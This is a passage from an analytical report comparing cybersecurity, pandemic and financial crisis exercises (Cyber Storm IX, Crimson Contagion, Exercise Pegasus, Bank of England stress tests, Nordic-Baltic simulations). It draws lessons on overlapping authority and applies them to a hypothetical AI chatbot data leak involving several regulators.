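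Confusion about federal roles has lasted a long time. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm* page, the 2010 exercise was the main test of the new National Cyber Incident Response Plan, including its division of roles and authorities. Fourteen years later, CISA found that the federal coordination arrangements were still "not well understood". It acknowledged that the plans needed to be clearer, and the government was already revising the national plan. Staff turnover could also explain some of the confusion, as could the participation of 100 or more companies, some of them for the first time.

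### Conflicting instructions

Companies in many sectors share warnings through industry bodies called information sharing and analysis centres. At Cyber Storm IX, these centres reported that when they gave the federal government sensitive information from a member about an attack, officials repeatedly asked them not to share it with other members. The centres exist to warn their members, so they had to choose between doing that and complying with the request. At other times, the government sent them intelligence without making clear whether they could pass it on.

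These were requests about handling information, which are easier to resolve than binding orders. None of CISA's findings describes two authorities giving a company incompatible orders, such as to delete leaked records and to preserve them as evidence. This doesn't show that such conflicts are rare, because they arise when authorities use their powers, and nothing in the findings suggests that any player issued an order.

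### Thresholds and deadlines that do not match

Cyber Storm IX tested an escalation threshold. Federal officials use a common scale to score the risk from a cyber incident. CISA convened a team that rated the fictional attack High, or orange, and the sector agencies agreed. After CISA's divisions compared their assessments, CISA briefed the White House's Cyber Response Group. The group recommended setting up a Unified Coordination Group, but thought an attack of this size should realistically count as Severe, or red. Several important agencies did not contribute to the score because they were short of staff.

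The disagreement changed little during the exercise, because the group recommended joint coordination anyway. It could matter more in a real crisis, where a higher rating might bring in more senior people or free up staff. The exercise ran out of time before players could see the Unified Coordination Group fully at work, so CISA learned how agencies decide that they need joint coordination, but not how they would settle an argument while coordinating. The scenario took about 18 months to plan, so even lengthy planning does not guarantee that an exercise will reach its hardest question. Planners who care most about that question could start the scenario after joint coordination has begun.

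CISA based the exercise on the rules in force in April 2024 and deliberately left out future reporting deadlines, including the 72-hour deadline for critical infrastructure. It told players to send any comments on the coming rule to the government's public consultation website. Using only current rules kept the exercise realistic, but no company had to work out how the new deadline would fit with its existing ones. The SEC's rule on disclosure within four business days had already taken effect for most listed companies, yet CISA did not discuss it in its findings. A company could therefore have finished the exercise without learning whether its lawyers and its security team were working to the same timetable.

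### Information that cannot pass

The most detailed findings concern barriers to sharing information. Some staff at companies and state governments held security clearances but still did not receive classified information from federal agencies, which they attributed to a lack of trust. Officials also took too long to decide how widely they could share a document, even when much of its content was already public or had come from companies. CISA notes that these complaints match an earlier review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, in which 13 of 21 organisations reported problems with limits on sharing classified or sensitive information. That review gives the finding more weight, since CISA usually reports that "some" or "many" players held a view without giving numbers.

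The 12 countries in Cyber Storm IX told one another broadly what was happening, but they often lacked the authority to share technical details or information from companies. Each country knew the others were under attack, but none had a full picture of the campaign. The same barrier would be serious in the chatbot case, because a regulator needs technical details to tell whether a leak abroad has the same cause as one at home.

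GridEx also found weaknesses in coordination. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces a recommendation that the control centres overseeing regional grids and the council that represents the electricity industry to government should communicate better in a large emergency. Another recommendation is that military bases and power companies should develop a shared understanding of how much electricity the bases need. The previous edition, in 2023, raised a separate and more technical communication problem. Executives and officials worried about losing the data links between control centres, as the American Public Power Association reported.

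Companies may also fail to ask for information they could get. During Cyber Storm IX, cloud providers had staff ready to help customers investigate, but the staff received far fewer questions than CISA had expected. Some customers still had not discovered that the cloud was involved when the exercise ended. Others had bought the service through a reseller and had no direct contact at the provider. Customers were also surprised by how little of their data a provider can see. If a bank buys its chatbot through a reseller, the model's developer may be the last to hear about a leak, and it may be unable to tell a regulator whose details the chatbot exposed.

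### When regulators take part as helpers

CISA lists regulators such as the SEC, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission among the participants, and the FDA took part as one of the food sector's two agencies. But CISA's findings describe them, if at all, as partners who share information and coordinate, and don't mention anyone opening an investigation, demanding documents or threatening a fine. In Europe, the Luxembourg government's *Luxembourg participates in the pan-European cybersecurity exercise Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) lists the country's regulator, the Luxembourg Institute of Regulation, alongside a response team, and includes NIS2's requirements among the things to test. This is closer to rehearsing a regulator's own job, but the list doesn't show whether the regulator used its powers.

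GridEx is unusual because NERC, which runs it, also enforces mandatory reliability standards, though it keeps its information-sharing centre separate from its enforcement staff. In *GridEx VIII*, Graham, who runs security and compliance at an electricity cooperative in North Dakota, explains that one of these standards requires companies to test their response plans at least every 15 months and another every 36 months, and that GridEx can count towards both. Small utilities can also use a ready-made version, choosing the injects that suit their systems and leaving out the rest. This probably helps explain why participation by small and medium utilities rose by 70 per cent. It also means that a utility can earn credit for an exercise without facing the injects it would find hardest.

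The larger problem is that companies may speak less freely to an authority that enforces rules than to one that offers help. Even in Cyber Storm IX, where nobody faced a real penalty, companies worried about legal liability, and some reported more slowly because managers and lawyers had to approve what they said. They would have had more reason to hold back if they had been reporting to an enforcer. An exercise in which every authority only offers help will therefore tend to make reporting look faster and more open than it would be in a real incident.

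The single reporting portal that players wanted has the same problem. Companies would like to report once, to an agency that helps them, and let the government pass the information on. But if the portal also forwards their reports to the SEC, a company's lawyers are likely to treat the first message to CISA as a message to the SEC. Players also recommended limiting access to officials who need the information, but this would reassure companies only if they knew whether those officials included enforcers. An exercise could test this by giving two groups of companies the same incident, telling only one group that regulators will see its first report, and comparing how quickly and fully each group reports.

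## What have pandemic exercises shown about who leads?

American agencies in Cyber Storm had a single directive that divided the work between them, but for an influenza pandemic they had two, which could put different departments in charge. One, from 2003, made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating federal operations during domestic emergencies. The other, from 2016, allowed a different department to lead when the threat was unusual, and the government's pandemic plans gave that job to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). FEMA, part of Homeland Security, was to coordinate support. HHS tested this arrangement in August 2019 in an exercise called Crimson Contagion.

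### How Crimson Contagion worked

HHS prepared for the exercise over several months by holding a tabletop for its own staff, another with Chicago and the state of Illinois, and a seminar for federal and state officials. In a separate 90-minute tabletop, senior officials from across the government agreed that HHS would lead, and officials at the seminar confirmed this. HHS's lead role therefore seemed settled before the main exercise began.

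That exercise was a functional one and ran from 13 to 16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the participants included 87 hospitals, more than 100 private health organisations and 74 local health departments or regional coalitions. Twelve states, 15 tribal nations or pueblos and 19 federal bodies also joined. The White House's National Security Council took part too. More than 35 operations centres opened, and controllers in Washington played the absent organisations.

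In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home by air. The first American case appears in Chicago. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, and the vaccine in the national stockpile does not match the strain. Play began 47 days after the Chicago case, when HHS had already declared a public health emergency. Because of this late start, players immediately faced the hard problems of coordination, whereas Cyber Storm IX ran out of time for them. The late start also created some artificial confusion, such as players not knowing which conference calls to join. HHS acknowledges that agencies in a real pandemic would probably have sorted this out by day 47.

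### A leader that could not give orders

After a hurricane, FEMA can give another federal agency a "mission assignment", an order to do a job that FEMA pays for from the Disaster Relief Fund. HHS had no equivalent. Its after-action report reviews the laws and directives that might have helped, each of which had a weakness.

| Law or directive | What it allows | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
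| Presidential Policy Directive 44 (2016) | A department other than Homeland Security can lead the response to an unusual threat | It gives that department no way to task or fund the others |
| Public Health Service Act | The health secretary leads the medical response and can take control of other agencies' emergency medical resources if they agree | It excludes the armed forces' resources, and declaring a health emergency unlocks very little help from other departments |
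| Economy Act (1932) | One federal agency can pay another for services | HHS had no money ready to pay, and could not request anything it lacked the authority to do itself |
| National Emergencies Act | The president can declare a national emergency | A declaration only makes use of powers in other laws, and brings HHS no money |
| Stafford Act | A presidential declaration opens the Disaster Relief Fund | Nobody was sure that a pandemic qualified |
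| Defense Production Act (1950) | The government can secure priority supplies from private companies and control how scarce goods are distributed | Players could not work out whether or how to use it for vaccines and masks |

The Stafford Act caused the most uncertainty. It provides for declarations of a "major disaster" or an "emergency", and its definition of a major disaster does not explicitly mention a pandemic, so HHS told senior readers that disaster money was probably unavailable. HHS's detailed findings are less pessimistic, because the Act defines an emergency more broadly and the president could probably have declared one. But a governor normally has to ask for the declaration, so help would probably have arrived state by state. The disaster fund could pay to distribute medicine but probably not to buy vaccines. HHS found only two precedents, both declarations made in 2000 when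 West Nile virus reached New York and New Jersey.

Without a declaration, neither HHS nor FEMA could assign work to another department and pay for it, which is a jurisdictional gap within a single government. HHS could ask Congress for extra money, but this often takes two months or more. Players estimated that making the vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion.

HHS designed the exercise, evaluated it and concluded that HHS needed more power and money, so its conclusions call for some caution. The legal findings are the easiest to trust because they rest largely on the wording of laws, which anyone can check. HHS also said it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new strain appeared, but this figure is weaker evidence because it depends on how severe HHS made the scenario. The legal analysis is also unclear about the Defense Production Act. One passage in the report counts preparing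 for an influenza pandemic as "national defense" under the Act, while another warns that the Act's definition of that term does not explicitly cover health care resources.

### Two meanings of "lead"

Officials had agreed that HHS would lead, but not what leading involved. Some thought HHS would run the entire federal response, while others thought it would run the medical side and FEMA would deal with the consequences for transport, energy and other sectors. During the exercise, players divided the lead this way, and other agencies and the states could not tell whom to report to. On the third day, the National Security Council called a video meeting at short notice, and 24 of the 29 invited departments and agencies joined. Participants were still unsure whether HHS or FEMA was in charge and whose instructions to expect.

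In discussion, everyone could accept that "HHS leads" because each official could interpret it differently. The disagreement surfaced only in the functional exercise, when people had to send a report or wait for an instruction. A facilitator could bring it out sooner, in a tabletop, by asking each player to name three orders that the lead authority could give them.

Leaders from HHS and FEMA worked together willingly. They met every day, drew up a joint structure on the first day and rearranged their morning briefings to fit each other's. But FEMA kept asking HHS what other departments should do outside medicine, and HHS often failed to answer before the exercise ended. A useful answer required someone who understood both influenza and its effects on the rest of the economy. A financial supervisor leading the response to the chatbot leak would have the same difficulty if a hospital asked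 it for instructions.

States also could not tell how leadership was divided within HHS between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the emergency preparedness office. Several tried to copy the federal structure so that each state official would have a federal counterpart, but nobody told them what the structure was.

### Two systems and two briefings

HHS and FEMA recorded requests for information in unconnected computer systems. When a question arrived in FEMA's system, HHS staff working at FEMA's operations centre typed it into their own, watched for an answer and typed the answer back into FEMA's. HHS staff elsewhere could not help because they had no access to FEMA's system.

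Before the exercise, officials had agreed that HHS would write a single briefing for the White House. HHS sent one on the first day, but on the second day FEMA sent another with some different information, and senior officials did not know which to rely on. FEMA used the template and mailing list that it normally uses in disasters, so habit is a more likely explanation than rivalry. Planners should expect the same of any regulator whose staff already know how to brief their own minister.

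The states did not know where to send questions. Most asked HHS's regional coordinators, some asked the CDC directly, and some asked the Food and Drug Administration about matters that belonged to the Department of Agriculture. Several states never received an answer, even after the exercise staff intervened. Others had to give one federal agency information they had already given to another. Many state press officers missed the calls meant for them because neither the CDC nor the preparedness office had their contact details.

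Some agencies altered the CDC's data without approval and improperly shared sensitive information, while others complained that the CDC's restrictions prevented them from making maps and reports for senior officials. HHS concluded that both problems arose because few people outside the CDC knew its rules. The fix therefore has to begin with explaining the rules, since relaxing them would not have stopped the improper sharing.

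### The UK, where the lead changes hands

The UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2023) classes it as a "Tier One command post exercise". In a command post exercise, leaders work from the control centres they would use in a real emergency. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes a Tier 1 exercise as a national one in which ministers take part and the government activates COBR, its crisis committee. The Senedd Public Accounts and Public Administration Committee's *Consideration of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry Module 1 Report* (2026) recounts the Inquiry's later finding that exercises held before the pandemic had pointed to needs such as contact tracing, isolation, protective equipment and extra capacity. These needs mainly concern what the country could do, rather than who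 would decide.

Exercise Pegasus tested decision-making more directly. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) led it with the UK Health Security Agency, and the core days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. These days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic caused by a fictional new enterovirus, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). In a House of Lords debate carried by Parallel Parliament (2026), the minister, Baroness Anderson, said that each phase had mobilised 6,000 professionals and that one purpose was to establish who was responsible for what, and "where there are holes that we need to fill".

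Under the UK's arrangements, DHSC leads the response to a pandemic at first. When the pandemic becomes a "whole-system emergency", the Cabinet Office activates a taskforce to coordinate the response across government. Everyone needs to know when the country has crossed this escalation threshold, because it changes who leads on specific decisions. For example, DHSC leads on deciding which workers get scarce protective equipment only until the taskforce is in place, so a prison governor who needs masks on the day of the handover has to know whom to ask.

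The Cabinet Office had set out these roles in an internal document in 2025. According to early findings in DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), the exercise still revealed a need for clearer decision-making roles, particularly for local bodies. The Cabinet Office will now review the document, including the points at which the response moves from one phase to the next.

Local feedback is mixed. Before Pegasus, 17 local resilience forums took part in a preparatory tabletop called Exercise Solaris. These forums are partnerships through which emergency services, councils and health bodies plan together. According to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*, they complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. After Pegasus, Lord Scriven, a vice-president of the Local Government Association, told the Lords that the forums were now clearer about their roles but had no money to keep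 the staff they had trained. His account and DHSC's finding could both be true if roles became clearer but not clear enough, though neither includes figures.

### Four governments, one exercise

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own governments, and DHSC describes pandemic preparedness as "primarily a devolved matter". All four governments endorsed the principles in DHSC's strategy, but the detailed actions apply only to England. The Scottish Government (2026) listed taking part in Pegasus as its response to the inquiry's call for a UK-wide exercise at least every three years.

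A group representing bereaved families told the Welsh Parliament's Public Accounts and Public Administration Committee that Wales seemed to have taken part in the exercise but not organised it. The Welsh Government replied that it had people on both the design and response teams and had helped to shape the objectives. A government's role in the design matters because the designers choose which decisions the players will face. If only one government writes the injects, the exercise may never include a decision that another government believes is its own.

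DHSC's early conclusion was that Pegasus showed the "crucial importance" of the four governments working together while respecting devolved responsibilities. This does not settle what happens if the Welsh Government wants to close schools and the UK Government does not want to pay for it. The Wales Council for Voluntary Action raised a more specific problem, saying that poor data sharing had left its people as "armchair passengers", although another voluntary organisation had a better experience. The same barrier stopped the British Red Cross from helping people after recent floods in Monmouthshire, when public bodies would not share the relevant data, according to Senedd Research's *Learning from COVID-19* (2026).

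Critics also questioned the design. In the Lords, Baroness Finn pointed out that separate exercise days with breaks between them cannot reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The South Wales fire service wanted exercises to cover two emergencies at once, such as an outbreak during severe flooding. Removing the breaks would put more strain on the lead authority, and adding a flood would put even more, because it would bring in different organisations with their own ideas about who is in charge.

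A fuller assessment has to wait for the official reports. The inquiry had recommended publishing an exercise's findings within three months. When an MP asked about this, the health minister Ashley Dalton referred to a later post-exercise report (Dalton, 2025, *Infectious Diseases*). DHSC then promised the full report by winter 2026, more than a year after the last core day. The Welsh health secretary announced that the UK and Welsh governments will each publish a report, and gave the end of 2026 as the date (Miles, 2026). The two reports could reveal more than one would, particularly if they differ on who was supposed to take a decision.

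### PANDEM-2: an exercise across borders

The EU-funded project PANDEM-2 developed software for managing pandemics, including an online dashboard. *The PANDEM-2 Simulation Exercise* (Houareau, Spieker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the national public health institutes of Germany and the Netherlands tried it out in a functional exercise on 15 and 16 March 2023. The 11 Dutch and six German players included epidemiologists, doctors, policy advisers and communication officers. Each team worked in a conference room at its own institute.

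The planners chose a fictional H5N1 bird flu pandemic as the scenario because it would put heavy pressure on intensive care. They wrote two lists of injects with the same structure, one adapted to each country. Of the 44 injects, 25 involved the dashboard and five involved a training version of the EU's Early Warning and Response System, which countries use to alert one another. Six other public health institutes supported this cross-border communication. Observers followed both teams by video and could see the players' screens, so they did not have to rely only on what players remembered afterwards.

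The evaluators held a group discussion straight after the exercise and later interviewed 16 of the 17 players, the four organisers and 17 project partners. They asked about the software, scenario, goals and organisation. Players and partners agreed that the exercise had met its objectives, and both teams gave all the crucial responses the organisers expected. The players found the scenario realistic, though "maybe a little too close to COVID" to be challenging.

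These results show that two countries can run a joint functional exercise with a small team, but they reveal little about who leads. The evaluation relied mainly on the opinions of people involved in the project. The published results do not include how long an alert took to reach the other country or whether the two teams chose compatible measures. More importantly, the organisers played the health ministries, local health authorities, the World Health Organization and the EU's disease agency, all from one email address. A real ministry might have disputed an institute's advice or taken over the response, but the simulated ministries could do so only if the organisers had planned it. Houareau and colleagues acknowledge that they had to simulate everyone else because of practical limits on the number of players.

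### Legal problems and plain shortages

Pandemic exercises produce long lists of problems that need different fixes. Stockpiling masks can address a shortage, but deciding who distributes them may require a new law.

| Problem | Examples from the exercises | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing power | HHS could not task or fund other departments | Legislation or a presidential order |
| Contested or unclear lead | HHS and FEMA divided the lead; British local bodies needed clearer decision-making roles | A plan that names who takes each decision and when the lead passes on |
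| Blocked information | Unconnected computer systems; unclear rules on CDC data; Welsh voluntary bodies without data | Shared systems, named contacts and permission to share |
| Shortage | Too few American factories for vaccines, masks and syringes; no money for British forums to keep trained staff | Stockpiles, manufacturing capacity and funding |

Some of the most useful findings from Crimson Contagion belong in more than one row. One state asked HHS for its full allocation of ventilators and vaccine doses from the national stockpiles. HHS refused because its assessment of conditions in the state did not support the request. The state was unprepared for the refusal because it believed that it was responsible for judging its own needs and that the supplies were already set aside for it. If ventilators had been unlimited, nobody would have noticed that the state and HHS each expected to make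 this decision.

School closures show how legal uncertainty can affect a pandemic response. The CDC recommended that states delay the start of term by six weeks, but local authorities and school districts controlled many of the decisions. Some schools closed while others stayed open, which confused the players. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week, and states also worried about children who depended on school meals. States were less likely to follow the CDC's advice until they heard disaster funding under the Stafford Act had been approved. Uncertainty over whether a pandemic qualified for that funding could therefore have kept schools open despite infections.

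Planners of an AI exercise can also use scarcity to expose hidden overlaps. In the chatbot scenario, the supplier might have only one team of engineers who can trace the leak. If the financial supervisor and the health regulator both demand that team on the same afternoon, the players will have to find out whether anyone has the authority to choose between them.

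## What do financial stress tests and crisis simulations show about cross-border authority?

Financial authorities know this kind of dispute well because a bank that fails in one country often leaves customers and debts in several others. They prepare for it with stress tests and crisis simulations. A stress test assesses how a firm or market would bear a severe scenario, such as a deep recession. In a crisis simulation, officials practice deciding what to do in such a scenario. People often use the two names loosely, so a regulator who has "stress-tested" a bank may know how much money it would have left but not whether the authorities could agree on how to use it.

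### What a capital stress test calculates

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it paid all its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors compare capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans for more than safe ones. To run a stress test, they start with today's figures, subtract projected losses and add projected income. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report December 2025* (2025) breaks that year's test results into items such as bad loans, trading, interest income and "management actions", the steps a bank would take to protect itself.

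The figures below are invented. They describe a bank with headquarters in country A and a subsidiary (a separate company it owns) in country B.

| Step | € billion |
|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 14.0 |
| Losses on loans | −7.0 |
| Losses on trading | −1.5 |
| Income after running costs | +3.5 |
| Planned dividends | −1.0 |
| Capital after the stress | 8.0 |

The bank starts with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and a capital ratio of 14%. In the recession its loans become riskier, its risk-weighted assets rise to €120 billion, and the ratio falls to 6.7% (8 ÷ 120). If the minimum is 7%, the bank needs €8.4 billion of capital and is €0.4 billion short. It then cancels the dividend, which raises its capital to €9 billion and its ratio to 7.5%, so it passes.

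Now suppose the parent company holds €7.8 billion of this capital against €90 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the subsidiary holds €1.2 billion against €30 billion. (This ignores how accountants treat the parent's stake in the subsidiary.) The parent's ratio is 8.7% and the subsidiary's is 4%. The subsidiary needs another €0.9 billion to meet its minimum, while the parent has €1.5 billion more than its own minimum.

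Country B's supervisor will want the parent to send the money at once. Country A's supervisor may want the parent to keep it in case the recession gets worse. Both positions are reasonable, and the group's ratio is 7.5% either way. Separate calculations for each country show how large the dispute is, but not who settles it or what happens if country B seizes the subsidiary before country A has replied.

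### Between a calculation and a rehearsal

The Bank of England has developed two kinds of exercise that fall between stress tests and crisis simulations. In both, firms work out how they would react, which a calculation for a single bank cannot capture.

| Tool | Who answers | Main question | What it can reveal about authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stress test | Banks and their supervisor | How much capital would be left? | Almost nothing |
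| System-wide exploratory scenario | Many kinds of financial firm | How would firms' reactions affect one another? | Whether one regulator's rules cause trouble in another's field |
| Cyber stress test | Firms that provide or use a critical service | What would an outage do, and how would firms limit the damage? | Whether firms think that regulators want incompatible things |
| Crisis simulation | Officials, sometimes with firms | Who decides, and how quickly? | Whether authorities can agree, if the scenario gives them a reason not to |

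The first system-wide exploratory scenario began in June 2023. Typical stress tests look at how firms' balance sheets fare in a crisis, whereas this one examined how firms' combined actions could make a shock worse (Insurance Journal, 2024). Around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis causes ten business days of sharp market movements, and a hedge fund outside the exercise defaults. Firms described what they would do, and the Bank of England worked with them over several rounds to explore how one group's actions would affect the others.

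The final report, from the Bank of England (2024), describes a serious mismatch between how much many non-bank firms expected to borrow and how much banks were willing to lend. The firms planned to raise cash through repo, a form of short-term borrowing secured on bonds. Banks could have lent more but generally would not at the start of the shock, and some might not even have renewed existing loans. The firms' mistake resembles that of the American local health officials who counted on national staff arriving quickly. The finding is more credible because the participating banks accounted for about 74% of banks' repo activity in UK government bonds, although firms were still predicting their own behaviour in a hypothetical crisis.

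The exercise also showed that safety rules can have side effects. UK pension schemes use funds that protect against changes in interest rates, and after a crisis in 2022 regulators pressed for those funds to hold bigger buffers. In the exercise, the funds asked pension schemes for cash to rebuild their headroom above the buffers, and some schemes raised it by quickly selling corporate bonds. This contributed to the corporate bond market seizing up, as firms tried to sell much faster than others would buy. A regulator looking only at the funds would have seen the buffers working. But the exercise examined firms' behaviour, so it did not test whether the authorities would agree to relax a buffer in time.

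A second system-wide exercise, on private markets, is under way. More than 40 firms are taking part, including 17 alternative asset managers such as Apollo and KKR (Reuters, carried by the Miami Herald, 2026). The Bank does not regulate asset managers, so they joined voluntarily. A financial supervisor could invite an AI supplier to an exercise on the same basis. But a supplier that expected to look bad could decline, so the exercise could miss the companies the supervisor most needed to understand.

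### A conflict that existed only in firms' minds

The 2024 cyber stress test was also voluntary, according to the Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. It concerned settlement, the step at which money and securities change hands. A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that firms modelled a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one.

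During such an attack, a bank may be able to process only a few transactions by hand, and the stability of the market can depend on which ones it chooses. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that some participants processed none. Some held back because a partial service would make it harder to reconcile their records later. Others believed that the fair-treatment rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers, would not let them put some customers ahead of others.

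The FCA disagreed with the firms, which had seen a conflict between two regulators' aims. It replied that putting the most important payments first was unlikely to break its rules when this protected the market, and that rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived was more likely to break them. A public clarification was enough, so the law did not have to change.

Neither regulator would have discovered this by asking the other, because it was the firms that had misunderstood. In the chatbot scenario, planners could ask the bank's lawyers to list every instruction they believe the bank cannot obey without breaking another rule. Each regulator concerned would then have to say whether the lawyers are right.

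The test also exposed gaps in knowledge. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* notes that firms did not fully understand how much disruption the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole system, would tolerate. Regulation Tomorrow adds that the customer managers who might be first to hear of a problem were not always familiar with the sector's joint response plan.

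Disconnection was a harder problem because a firm that cuts its link to a compromised system protects itself but can no longer process transactions through it, which may spread the disruption to others. The findings encourage firms to explore whether they could keep a reduced connection. Regulators could consider the same option for a faulty AI system. For example, a hospital might be able to keep using a chatbot to book appointments while blocking its access to patient records.

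### National simulations in the UK and Denmark

In the UK's SIMEX exercises, authorities and firms rehearse their joint response in real time. On 9 November 2018, the Bank of England, the FCA, the Treasury and 29 of the most important financial firms and market infrastructures responded to a simulated cyberattack of growing intensity. They took part remotely and met on conference calls. Afterwards, each firm described in writing how it would cope with a long outage at one of the world's most important banks.

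The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) found that firms differed widely in their willingness to suspend services when they could no longer trust their systems, which could have serious effects on the wider economy. Firms also stored data so differently that they would have struggled to help a paralysed bank serve its customers. They coordinated well at a strategic level but less well at an operational one. Communication was the clearest success. Agreed public statements were ready in under an hour, and the Bank linked this to fixes made after the previous exercise in 2016.

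All four findings concern the firms and their joint arrangements. None describes a disagreement between the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury, which helped to organise the exercise. The three authorities may have worked together smoothly, or the scenario may have given them nothing to disagree about.

Later notices are less informative. FStech's *Bank of England tests UK's resilience to major disruption* describes the aims of an exercise that followed the 2018 one. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) announces a more extreme scenario, in which an infrastructure failure forces the whole sector to shut down and restart, but contains no findings. A restart tests authority well because someone has to decide when restarting is safe, and banks that are ready early will press to reopen before the others.

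In 2025 Denmark's financial supervisor and central bank tested 11 banks, data centres and other companies with a scenario in which attackers had been altering securities trading data for weeks, so that even the backups might be wrong. According to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026), the test combined written tabletops and questionnaires with live sessions. Participants could think carefully about a decision in one phase and make the next one under pressure.

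Each firm had to run its own crisis team while contributing to the sector's joint crisis group, and the firms and authorities found this difficult. The central bank concluded that they need to clearly define roles and decision-making powers in advance for when both levels are working at once. The attack had affected firms differently, so it was not obvious when or how to reopen. The organisers are now developing a joint playbook for a breakdown in securities trading. The published findings leave open who could overrule a bank that insisted on reopening early.

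One question the central bank suggests for other companies is whether they have an agreement on priorities with any supplier that also serves many of their competitors. This question applies directly to AI. A bank that shares a chatbot supplier with a hospital and ten other banks could ask it before an exercise begins, and would probably find that its contract promises help but does not specify when the help will come.

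### Eight countries and three fictional banks

The Nordic and Baltic countries have rehearsed a cross-border banking crisis. Large banks operate throughout the region, but the countries don't share a single set of authorities. Finland and the three Baltic states belong to the EU's Banking Union, in which the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks and the Single Resolution Board plans for their failure. Denmark and Sweden are in the EU but outside the Banking Union. Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but apply much of its financial law through a separate agreement.

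The ministries, central banks, supervisors and resolution authorities of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries meet in the Nordic-Baltic Stability Group and have agreed to hold regular simulations. The group formed a planning team under Sweden's central bank in 2017 and held a simulation in 2019, which an International Monetary Fund staff member observed. LSM's *Nordics and Baltics run financial crisis drill* described the public details of the scenario as "quite vague", apart from its use of fictitious banks.

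About 450 people from more than 30 authorities took part in the September 2024 exercise, which involved three fictional banks that operated across borders. It ran for five hours a day on three days, with rest days in between. The planners wrote more than 150 tailored documents. According to Norges Bank (2024), Norway's central bank, the Danish resolution authority, Finansiel Stabilitet, led the planning team, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman advised it.

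The exercise took seventeen months to plan, more than a month for every hour of play. Much of this effort probably went into working out the details of the banks, because officials cannot argue about whether a subsidiary should receive money unless they know how much capital it has, who its creditors are and what its parent can afford. Officials also had to divide their attention among three banks, as they would in a regional crisis.

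The participating authorities' public report says that existing plans and cooperation arrangements helped the response. Officials already belong to standing groups for real banks that meet in normal times, so the exercise could test an existing system for working together. In Crimson Contagion, by contrast, the players had to draw up a joint structure on the first day.

The planners also made the exercise easier in several ways. No private banks took part, so no bank's executives or lawyers could delay, withhold figures or threaten to sue. The scenario excluded cyberattacks and geopolitical risk, which kept security agencies and foreign ministries out of the discussion. The planners waived some of the formalities normally required for decisions. This saved time, but an authority often discovers through such formalities that it needs a minister's signature or a board meeting. The rest days,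 like the breaks in Exercise Pegasus, gave officials time to recover, while authorities dealing with a real bank failure often have only a weekend before the markets open.

The public report also contains little about disagreements. The exercise involved eight countries and three failing banks, so some authorities must have had different interests, since money that protects depositors in one country may come from taxpayers or creditors in another. Either the authorities resolved these differences quickly or they chose not to publish them. The exercise is good evidence that a large group of authorities can follow a common plan, but weaker evidence that they would keep following it during a serious conflict over who pays.

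### Colleges: coordination agreed in advance

The standing groups are called colleges, and the EU has two kinds. A supervisory college brings together the supervisors of a banking group while the group is healthy. The parent company's supervisor chairs it, and members share information and try to agree on matters such as how much capital the group needs. A resolution college prepares for the group's failure. In a resolution, an authority takes control of a failing bank and keeps its essential services running, while shareholders and some creditors bear the losses.

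Members of a resolution college write a plan for the group. They decide, for instance, whether the parent's authority would handle the whole group or each country would handle its own part. In the example above, they could agree in advance how losses in country B reach the parent in country A, and how much loss-absorbing debt the subsidiary must hold in the meantime.

The EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 also sets rules for what happens when a banking group's foreign subsidiary fails. The authority in the subsidiary's country must notify the authority responsible for the whole group and describe what it intends to do. The group authority then assesses whether this would endanger the rest of the group. If it has not given its assessment within 24 hours, or a longer period the two have agreed, the subsidiary's authority may go ahead. If the group authority sees a danger,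 it can propose a joint scheme. An authority that disagrees with the scheme may still act alone to protect its own financial system, but it must give its reasons.

Under these rules, the authorities' powers still overlap and two authorities can take incompatible action, but each knows whom to call, how long to wait and what it may do if nobody answers. The EU's AI rules allow a much longer wait, giving the AI Office up to four months to answer a national authority's request.

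A college for a widely used AI supplier could include the AI Office, the data protection authority, and the financial and health regulators of the countries with the most users. Before a crisis, its members would agree who leads, what each can order and which information they may exchange. Above all, they would need a rule for what happens when a member does not respond, like the one in the banking directive. Setting up a college for every supplier would be too expensive, so it would make sense only for those on which many essential services depend.

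The comparison has limits. Members of a resolution college work under closely related laws and share an interest in avoiding a banking crisis. Members of an AI college would have less in common, and an agreement between them could not give them powers they lack under their own laws. Resolution colleges are also organised around a single bank, while an attack or a faulty AI model can hit many banks at once. Resolution planning has itself faced hard tests, such as the rescue of Credit Suisse in 2023. Northern Rock's failure in 2007 predates the directive.

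The EU is building a separate framework for cyber incidents that threaten the whole financial system. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to that system, recommended it in December 2021. According to Neopay's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents*, the ESRB had found that under existing crisis arrangements, financial authorities could fail to coordinate in a major cross-border incident. It also wanted them to prepare to work with bodies they rarely deal with, such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

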